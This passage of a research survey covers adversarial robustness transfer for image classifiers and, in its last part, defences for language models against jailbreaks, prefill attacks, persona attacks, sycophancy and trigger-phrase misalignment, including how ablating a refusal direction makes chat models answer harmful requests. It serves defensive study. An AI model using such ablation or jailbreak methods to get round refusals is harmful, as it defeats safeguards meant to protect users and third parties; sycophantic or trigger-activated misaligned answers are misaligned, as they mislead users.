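This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh, who show that resistance to L1 and L-infinity may be hard to combine, because Croce and Hein start from a classifier that already has both. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), they used the hull to justify a kind of adversarial training that takes less computation because it leaves out L2 and trains only on L1 and L-infinity.

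### Training against several norms in 2025 and 2026

That shortcut is still in use. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that picks one norm at random for each batch of images, and its ImageNet training uses only L1 and L-infinity.

The gains since 2019 have been modest. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlated network weights to *RAMP* (2024), a method designed to reduce the conflict between norms. They compared the result with older methods on CIFAR-10, using the same small network design. The L1 limit was always 12. The smaller limits were 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and the larger ones 8/255 and 1.5. "All three" is the percentage of images that withstood attacks in every norm:

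| Training method | Smaller limits, L2 | Smaller limits, all three | Larger limits, L2 | Larger limits, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L-infinity only | 64.1 | 55.4 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 63.6 | 56.4 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 64.9 | 59.1 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 65.3 | 59.9 | 37.6 | 37.5 |

Seven years of work raised accuracy against all three norms by 3.5 points at the smaller limits and 1.9 at the larger ones.

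The top row shows how far training on the extremes protects against L2 attacks. At the larger limits, the hull covers L2 changes of up to 0.61 but the test allows 1.5, and training without L2 does about ten points worse against L2 attacks than training with it. At the smaller limits, the test also goes beyond the hull (0.5 against 0.31), yet leaving out L2 did not weaken protection against L2 attacks. The hull is therefore only a rough guide for real networks.

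Many robust classifiers are still trained against attacks in a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points lower against the worst norm than against L-infinity attacks. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to the models trained against L-infinity attacks, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments.

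Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) published the widest recent transfer table in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. It covers 21 attacks, including attacks bounded in each of the three norms, elastic warping, fog, a whirlpool distortion and an attack guided by a model of human perception. They took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L-infinity attacks, trained it briefly on one attack, and recorded how its accuracy against the others changed.

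More training on L-infinity attacks raised accuracy against L2 attacks by 7.7 points, while training on L2 attacks lowered accuracy against L-infinity attacks by 10.5 points. Training on norm attacks helped against most other types of attack, but training on the other types usually weakened the network against norm attacks. Training on JPEG attacks did the most harm overall.

L2 training weakened this network's existing protection against L-infinity attacks, whereas Kang and colleagues found L2 the better choice. The results may not conflict, because Kang and colleagues trained each network from the start, with no earlier protection to lose. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the network's weights drifting away from values that had worked against earlier attacks. Three passes through the data may also have been too few for reliable results, since training on an attack that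 alters blocks of pixels reduced accuracy even against that attack.

Training on all 21 attacks together avoided most of this damage. Average accuracy rose from 31.1% to about 53% against the norm attacks and from 35.9% to about 50% against the others, with no loss on clean images. Tramèr and Boneh's method computes every attack at every step, so training takes longer as the number of attacks grows. Wang and colleagues found that choosing one attack at random for each step gave almost the same accuracy in a twentieth of the time. Their own method, which favours attacks whose training has recently helped against others, was only slightly better than random choice.

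### Small and large changes

Protection can also fail to carry over within a single norm when the size of the change differs. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at one L-infinity limit each and tested them with PGD at all the others. The limits are in steps of 1/255, and the figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

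| Training limit | Clean images | Test limit 1 | Test limit 2 | Test limit 4 | Test limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Training against strong attacks protects against weak ones better than the reverse. Training at a limit of 8 has a gain ratio of 0.77 against attacks at a limit of 1, while training at 1 has a ratio of 0.48 against attacks at 8. We should expect this because every change within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so an image that withstands the strong attack must also withstand the weak one. Training at 8 is still less effective against attacks at 1 than training at 1 is, because it makes the classifier less accurate in general, as the column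 for clean images shows.

A single ratio for "L-infinity training" therefore means little unless the perturbation limits in training and testing are known. When the limit is 1 in training and 8 in testing, transfer within one norm is weaker than the transfer from L1 to L-infinity that Tramèr and Boneh measured.

Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input and uses it to adjust its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it matched or beat the separately trained classifiers at nearly every attack strength, with 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% at a limit of 8. A defender would rarely know the strength in advance, although Hou and Liu report that the network tolerates a wrong setting. The network did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where a larger version scored 21.8% at a limit of 8, compared with 39.6% for a classifier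 trained only at that limit.

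## Training against a perceptual distance to cover unseen attacks

Training on several attacks at once requires a list of them, and an attacker can choose one that isn't on it. To make protection transfer to unlisted attacks, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a classifier against any change that people would hardly notice, whatever operation produces it. If most attacks are hard to see, such a classifier should withstand them without training on them specifically.

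Norms define that set of changes poorly, because equally visible attacks can differ greatly in norm. An L-infinity limit wide enough to include spatial and recolouring attacks would also admit changes so large that training would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore needed a distance that is similar for all similarly visible changes.

### How LPIPS compares two images

They chose LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), published in 2018. It compares how an image network responds to two pictures:

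1. Run both pictures through the network and record the output of several layers. At each position in a layer, the output is a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Scale every list to a length of 1.
3. Divide the numbers in each layer by $\sqrt{wh}$, where $w$ and $h$ are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and take the straight-line distance between the two vectors:

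$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, and outputs $(3, 4)$ for one picture and $(4, 3)$ for another. Scaling each output to unit length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, which are about 0.28 apart. An output of $(6, 8)$ would be at distance zero from $(3, 4)$ because its channels are in the same proportion.

The original version also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out. They computed the distance from either AlexNet, an older image classifier, or the network being trained. The AlexNet version uses five layers with no negative outputs, so the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. In training, they limited the distance to 0.5 or 1.

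The distance was checked against human vision in a study of seven attacks at three strengths. Participants saw an original photo and an attacked copy for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The average AlexNet distance of an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed it ($r = 0.94$). Because this correlation is between averages, the distance could still be badly wrong for individual images. Some of the attacks were easy to see. At medium strength, people noticed 42% of recolourings, compared with 11% of L-infinity changes.

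### How the attack searches within the limit

The strongest attack in the study, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that maximises

$$M(\tilde{x}) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, \tilde{x}) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $M$ is the margin by which the best-scoring wrong class beats the right one. The second term is zero while the image stays within the limit $\epsilon$ and grows steadily outside it. The search works as follows:

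1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Compute the direction in which the expression rises fastest.
3. Take a tiny trial step to see how quickly the LPIPS distance grows in that direction, then choose a step that changes the distance by about $\eta$.
4. Repeat, while $\eta$ shrinks from $\epsilon$ to a tenth of $\epsilon$.
5. If the image ends up outside the limit, multiply $\lambda$ by 10 and search again, for up to five values of $\lambda$.
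6. Pull the image back if it is still outside.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of this attack in the usual adversarial training objective. The faster version raises $\lambda$ during a single search and skips the last step, so some training images exceed the limit.

### Accuracy against attacks left out of training

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 photos that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. The spatial attack bends the image slightly. The last column counts only photos that were classified correctly under all four attacks. "Worst of four" training uses whichever of the four attacks is most harmful for each image.

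| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

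PAT did at least as well against all four attacks as training on them directly, and took a quarter of the time. With the AlexNet distance, its gain ratio is 0.59 against L-infinity, 0.70 against L2, 1.20 against the spatial attack and 1.04 against recolouring. The last two ratios exceed 1 because matched training was too mild. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the limit in matched training, its accuracy rose to 76.1% against the spatial attack and 81.2% against recolouring, which reduces PAT's ratios to 0.85 and 0.83.

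Accuracy on clean images is between 12 and 23 points lower than with ordinary training. The two PAT rows differ partly because the limit was 0.5 for the network's own distance and 1 for AlexNet's.

On 100 classes of ImageNet, with JPEG attacks as a fifth type, PAT cost between 13 and 17 points on clean images:

| Trained on | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
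| No attack | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

L2 training does nearly as well as PAT, or better, against L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. PAT's advantage comes from the spatial and recolouring attacks, where L2 training is weakest. PAT therefore more than doubles the share of images that withstand all five attacks, although its average over the five is only about 7 points higher (46.4% versus 39.5%).

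PAT also helped against random corruptions. On the 100 classes, the exception was ImageNet-C's weather group, which includes fog. Corruptions in that group added slightly more error after PAT than after ordinary training, but less than after L2 training.

### Is this transfer or coverage?

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, object that the perceptual attack is stronger than the test attacks and already includes much of what those attacks can do. They call an attack unforeseen only if it can do everything the training attack can and more. By that definition, PAT's test attacks are mostly foreseen, even though the training does not specify them.

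However, the average test attack on CIFAR-10 exceeded the training limits. Its AlexNet distance was 1.13, slightly above the limit of 1. Measured with a PAT-trained network's own distance, it was 0.88, well above the limit of 0.5. PAT networks therefore resisted many changes larger than the nominal limit, though the unprojected training images had also exceeded it.

The protection depends heavily on that limit. With the network's own distance, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 cut accuracy against the spatial attack from 46.4% to 10.3%, and against all four attacks from 21.9% to 4.9%. A defender who expects unknown attacks has no obvious way to choose the right value.

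PAT gave little protection against the perceptual attack itself. LPA reduced the best PAT network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet classes. Many faint changes therefore still fool these networks, and the high scores in the tables apply to narrower attacks.

### ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of unforeseen attacks

A method can score well on a test of four or five attacks just because it happens to suit them. The current version of ImageNet-UA, by Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Defenders must not train on the test attacks. Every attack is a function $A(x, \delta)$ that draws something on the image $x$ or distorts it, and PGD searches for the most harmful settings $\delta$. In the "wood" attack, for instance, $\delta$ controls a pattern of rings like the grain of a plank.

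The main score averages accuracy over eight of these attacks at medium strength: wood, JPEG, snow, elastic warping, textured noise (Gabor), coloured polygons (kaleidoscope), pixelation, and "glitch", which shifts colours within horizontal bars. People still recognised 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The table shows some of the results, with L-infinity accuracy at a limit of 4/255:

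| Model | Clean | L-infinity | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| Vision transformer, L-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt, L-infinity training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
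| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Robustness to one norm only loosely predicts the score. The two are correlated among adversarially trained models, but ConvNeXt-V2 fails on every L-infinity attack and still scores almost twice as high as the ResNet-50 trained against them. Training against larger perturbations in one norm can even reduce robustness to unforeseen attacks. In the benchmark's first version, which used six attacks and a different score, Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity training limit from 4/255 to 32/255. The network's L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while its average on the unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

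The mean also combines two different kinds of resistance. Large models without adversarial training do best against elastic warping and polygons, while the adversarially trained transformer and ConvNeXt do best against JPEG and snow. Models with a mean of 20 or 25 can therefore fail on different attacks.

DINOv2's first place is doubtful. Its 15.3% score against L-infinity attacks was measured with PGD, and a stronger set of attacks reduced it to zero, even at half the limit. The same attacks lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the eight benchmark attacks also rely on PGD, a better search method might lower DINOv2's benchmark score too.

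On the 100-class subset, PAT scored 26.2, compared with 25.0 for L2 training, 17.5 for L-infinity training and 3.2 for ordinary training. The same paper elsewhere gives 22.6 for the best norm-trained network, so PAT's lead is between 1 and 4 points. This lead is smaller than in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, probably because polygons or wood grain drawn over a photo differ more from the faint changes PAT trains on.

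Other methods also raised the score on the CIFAR-10 version. Adding PixMix, an augmentation that mixes photos with other pictures, to L-infinity training at 4/255 raised it from 37.3 to 45.1. A method that learns to generate training noise reached 51.1. Ordinary L-infinity training reached 51.5 with a thousand times as many images, produced by a generative model, so a defender may be able to get similar transfer from more data.

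### Bounding the loss under an unseen attack

Dai and colleagues ask how much worse a classifier can do when the attacker has more freedom than the training assumed. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final part $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. If $N(x)$ is the set of images an attacker can make from $x$, the variation is the largest difference between the features of two such images, averaged over the data:

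$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Let $S$ be the attack used in training, $T$ the wider attack used later, and $L_S$ and $L_T$ the average losses under the worst change each allows. Then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\, \sigma\, V(h, T)$$

The extra loss under the unseen attack is at most the amount by which that attack can move the features, multiplied by two constants, $\sigma$ and $\rho$. The bound assumes that $g$ magnifies differences between features by at most $\sigma$, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the scores. It holds because the worst image in $S$ also belongs to $T$, so its features differ from those of the worst image in $T$ by at most the variation.

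The defender doesn't know $T$ and so can't compute $V(h, T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore need an expansion function $s$ that is increasing, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$. If one exists, reducing the variation under the known attack also lowers the upper bound on the variation under the unknown one.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. If training uses only clean images, the known variation is zero no matter how much the network's features change under attack. For linear features and norm attacks, Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists, provided the features aren't vastly more sensitive to some directions of change than to others. For neural networks, they have only measurements, which cover 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each training norm. In these, the variation under wider norm attacks stayed below a straight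 line of modest slope.

### What the variation penalty adds

The bound suggests adding the variation to the training objective:

$$\min_f \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the raw class scores.

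With L2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy against an attacker who could also use the spatial attack from 0.8% to 34.4%. Against an attacker who could use any of the tested attacks, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%. Accuracy against the training attack hardly changed, and clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With L-infinity training, the corresponding gain was from 2.5% to 12.6%, but clean accuracy fell by ten percentage points.

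Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to PAT with the AlexNet distance. The table includes an unpenalised run by Laidlaw and colleagues at a limit of 0.7:

| Limit | Penalty | Clean | All four | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 86.6 | 2.1 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.7 | None | 80.0 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 |
| 1.0 | None | 71.6 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 |
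| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 24.9 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 80.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 28.8 | 29.4 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

At the wider limit, the penalty raises accuracy against all four attacks by only one point, although accuracy against LPA triples to 30.8%. It is much more useful at the narrower limit, where it gives nearly the same protection as unpenalised training at a limit of 1, with clean accuracy 13.5 points higher. But it also lowers accuracy against each norm attack by about seven points, so the network hasn't simply become less sensitive to every change.

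On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, the penalty raised PAT's score from 26.2 to 29.5 and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss under a new attack, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty than the theorem is.

### Blind spots in the distance

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so small changes can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which people unanimously judged one of two distorted pictures to be closer to the original. They then altered the closer picture imperceptibly until the metric rated the other one as closer. Every metric they tested was vulnerable, including LPIPS, and spatial changes computed against LPIPS also fooled other metrics.

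Later work found the same weakness by other means. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes pixel changes of at most 0.05 that produce a large LPIPS distance between pictures that look the same. *LipSim* (2023) showed the same problem in a newer metric, DreamSim, whose average distance rose from 0 to 0.6.

In all these cases the metric overestimates a faint change, so PAT would leave that change out of training. An attacker could then look for images that fool the classifier and have a large LPIPS distance. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study doesn't resolve this objection, because LPA keeps the LPIPS distance small. It can therefore reveal visible changes that the metric underrates, but not invisible ones that it overrates.

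One reply is to make the metric robust as well. *R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to LPIPS, and the resulting metric correctly rates the faint changes as small. *LipSim* proposes a metric with a provable limit on how much a small change can affect its output. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training of CLIP improves its agreement with human judgements and its resistance to attack. This makes the objection less serious, but a robust metric doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. The direct test would be to train a classifier using PAT with one of these metrics, then attack it with faint changes that ordinary LPIPS overrates.

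### Unseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy is still low when an attacker can choose among several attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trained classifiers on L2 and spatial attacks, but not on L-infinity or recolouring attacks. Without a regularisation penalty, its best classifier withstood all four attacks on about 10% of images. With the penalty, this rose to between 18% and 19%, and clean accuracy stayed at 85%. Most of the remaining failures came from L-infinity attacks, against which accuracy was below 20%, compared with about 43% for recolouring.

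Defences that process the image before classifying it score much higher. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a generative model to remove the perturbation, an approach called purification. On CIFAR-10 it reached 65.1% against unseen L1 attacks with a limit of 12 and 73.6% against unseen L2 attacks with a limit of 1. PAT with the AlexNet distance reached 33.3% at the same L2 limit. However, each score is against a single norm, and none covers spatial or recolouring attacks. Purification can also cause gradient masking, so its results depend especially on the strength of the attack.

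A defender can also try to detect attacked images and reject them. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained a detector on two gradient attacks, one of them PGD, and tested it on four others. The detector was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time and caught at least 98% of the attacked images. If half of the test images were attacked, as the figures imply, it also flagged between 5% and 11% of the clean ones. That would be a serious problem in a system where attacks are rare.

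## Language models: one defence against several kinds of attack

A chat model should refuse harmful requests and keep its answers steady when a user puts pressure on it. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request, or surrounds it with other text, so that the model answers instead of refusing. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Milder pressure can also make a model fail. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. Some models produce increasingly distressed text, which researchers call frustration, when a user keeps rejecting their answers.

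Unlike pixel changes, these attacks have no common measure of size, so overlapping norm balls can't explain transfer between them. Most explanations assume that the attacks disturb the same thing inside the model.

### Consistency training

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four ways of training a model to withstand pressure. All four use pairs of prompts, a clean one $x$ that contains only the question and a wrapped one $\tau(x)$ that adds the pressure. Training makes the model respond to the wrapped prompt as the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, responds to the clean one:

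$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[d\big(f_{\theta_0}(x),\, f_\theta(\tau(x))\big)\Big]$$

The methods differ in what they compare ($f$) and how they measure the difference ($d$):

| Method | What has to match | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|
| BCT (bias-augmented consistency training) | The words of the answer | Cross-entropy, which is high when the clean answer is improbable under the wrapped prompt |
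| ACT (activation consistency training) | The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to | Squared distance |
| MLPCT (MLP consistency training) | The numbers inside the MLP blocks, which process each word separately | One minus the cosine similarity |
| AttCT (attention consistency training) | The attention weights, which set how much each word draws on earlier ones | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions |

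The attack prompts come from a prepared set, so this training is closer to augmentation training than to adversarial training. It also can't teach the model any new good behaviour, because the targets are what the model already does on clean prompts.

Three of the methods have nothing to correct in some attacks, such as prefill attacks, which add words after the question. A language model processes text from left to right, so these words don't change the numbers it computes while reading the question. Only BCT, which compares answers, has anything to train on. The prefill attack rate is the share of harmful requests the model answers under attack minus the share it answers without the attack. BCT cut this rate from 36% to zero on Gemma-3-27B-IT, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, and from 52% to zero on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. ACT raised Gemma's rate to 80%.

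Within one attack family, BCT can transfer completely. A persona attack gives the model harmless biographical facts about someone until it answers as that person. Given 32 facts about a tyrant or villain, a Gemma model without BCT took on the identity 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, the rate was zero for all 44 people tested, 43 of whom were not in the training data. Training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well.

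BCT also helped with models that give misaligned answers only when a prompt contains a phrase from their training. On one dataset, it cut the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the exact phrase from 29–40% to nearly zero. It cut the rate for paraphrases and indirect versions of the phrase to 3% or less.

### Transfer between four threats

To look for transfer between families, Gautam and colleagues tested three trained versions of Gemma-3-27B-IT on four threats. Lower is better in every column:

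| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy column shows how much a user's wrong suggestion raises the chance of that wrong answer, relative to the untrained model. Frustration is another model's 0-to-10 rating of the replies, averaged over 20 rejections.

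Gautam and colleagues highlight that sycophancy training cut the prefill attack rate from 0.52 to 0.34 and that jailbreak training cut sycophancy from 1.00 to 0.42. But they also report that frustration training raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87 and that sycophancy training raised frustration from 4.50 to 5.91.

Their explanation is that transfer is positive when two threats need the same correction and negative when they need opposite ones. In sycophancy, jailbreaks and prefill attacks, confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong response, and the model should keep to its original one. Training on one of these threats can therefore help with another. Frustration training teaches the model to stay calm and keep engaging with the user, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

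### Problems with the figures

The main example of negative transfer is probably a labelling error. The paper's appendix gives the same two numbers for the same harmful requests, but as refusal rates, by which frustration training raised refusals from 49% to 87%. Shah, who did the frustration work, also reports them as an improvement. The untrained model refused about half of the requests, so its refusal rate and attack success rate are nearly equal and easy to confuse. If the appendix is right, jailbreak success fell from 51% to 13%. Part of that gain is not due to frustration, since training on ordinary instructions raised refusals to 65%. Gautam, Shah and colleagues still repeat, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, that frustration training makes the model worse at refusing jailbreaks.

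The other loss seems to come from the training method, MLPCT, which apparently makes this model more prone to frustration whatever the training data. When the researchers used MLPCT on frustration itself, the score rose to 5.87, almost the same as the 5.91 after sycophancy training.

The gains are uncertain too. All three kinds of training lowered the prefill attack rate by similar amounts, which would also happen if the starting figure of 0.52 were too high. The appendix reports rates of 0.52 for Llama and 0.36 for Gemma on a different set of prefill attacks. The match with Llama's figure may be a coincidence, but if someone copied that figure into the wrong table and the correct one is near 0.36, the fall to 0.34 would be very small.

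The first trained model scores 0.04 in the sycophancy column. In the detailed results, a wrong suggestion raised the chance of the wrong answer by 26.7 percentage points before training and 3.9 after, a ratio of 0.15. The 0.04 therefore looks like the rate after training, not the ratio. If the 0.42 below it is also a rate, jailbreak training made sycophancy worse. If it is a ratio, jailbreak training protected against sycophancy better than BCT on sycophancy did, which scored 0.66.

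Jailbreak training didn't protect even against jailbreaks, whose success rate was 0.49 before training and 0.51 after. Gautam and colleagues say in their summary that they "cherry-picked" the strongest method for each threat, but AttCT had cut jailbreak success on this model to 0.24.

The largest transfer in the table is from jailbreaks to frustration, though it isn't one of the two gains the paper highlights. Jailbreak training lowered the frustration score by 3.69 points, compared with 3.96 for training on frustration itself, a gain ratio of 0.93. Ordinary instruction training lowered the score to 3.20, which accounts for about a third of the drop from jailbreak training. Training on jailbreaks should not have helped so much with frustration if refusing dangerous requests and staying calm under rejection needed opposite corrections.

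Further tests of the frustration-trained model give better support for their explanation. A misleading argument in the prompt swayed the model 14.4 percentage points more often than before, as expected if it had learned to go along with the user. Under persona attacks, the model's alignment score, from 0 to 100, rose from 52.6 to 62.5 when the biographical facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. However, Shah reports no significant change in the second case, so this result is also in doubt.

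The study also compares how the four methods change a smaller Gemma model. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT shift its internal numbers in similar ways, with cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer, while BCT produces an unrelated shift. This suggests the first three are variants of one defence. The comparison doesn't explain transfer between threats, because all the training was on sycophancy.

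### A direction for refusal

Experiments on refusal alone suggest more precisely what several attacks might have in common. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one piece of text at one layer. In the smaller Gemma model, the list has 2,560 numbers. A direction is a list of as many numbers that describes a way the activation can change. If a direction $\hat r$ is scaled to length 1, the product $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how strongly the direction is present in activation $x$.

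Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions, $\nu$, from the average on harmful ones, $\mu$. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction, and removing it from an activation leaves $x'$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}, \qquad x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

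Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging $(4, 1)$ for harmful instructions and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. The refusal direction would be $(1, 0)$, and removing it would change a harmful request's activation from $(5, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$. Later layers could then no longer use the first number to tell that the request was harmful.

In all 13 open-weight chat models studied, with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the model answer harmful requests it had refused. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

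The effect of removing this direction depends on the model. After removal, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of 159 harmful requests. Three Llama 2 models did so for only 4–23% of the requests with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), but for 61–80% without it. Something other than this direction must help Llama 2 refuse when the system prompt is present.

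### Vectors from one jailbreak that stop another

If different jailbreaks work by weakening the same direction, a correction derived from one should also stop others. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested this without retraining, using four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, changes of style and computer-generated strings that mean nothing to a reader. A jailbreak vector is the average difference between a model's activations on the same requests with and without one type of jailbreak.

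For each type of attack that worked well, they collected 20 successful examples, so the starting success rate was 100%. They then subtracted the vectors, one at a time, while the model was answering. This lowered the average success rate across all types to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. The vector from the meaningless strings lowered it to 0% in all three models where they tried it. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the average between 57% and 71%, and some of those apparent successes were garbled answers.

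The vectors point in broadly similar directions, with most cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues looked for a common cause in how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, which they measured by comparing the model's activations with a direction for harmfulness. Effective jailbreaks lowered this measure in most of the models, but the jailbreaks that lowered it most weren't consistently the most successful.

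Subtracting a vector might also work simply by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. No jailbreak would succeed against a model that refused every request, so the low success rates alone don't show that the jailbreaks share a mechanism.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) used the refusal direction for training in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first compared four kinds of jailbreak and found that each shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the direction to its usual strength during an attack, all four jailbreaks largely stopped working.

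Their method, ReFAT, works as follows:

1. Compute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Remove it from the model's activations on some of the harmful training requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to answer harmless ones normally.
4. Recompute the direction every four steps, because training changes the activations.

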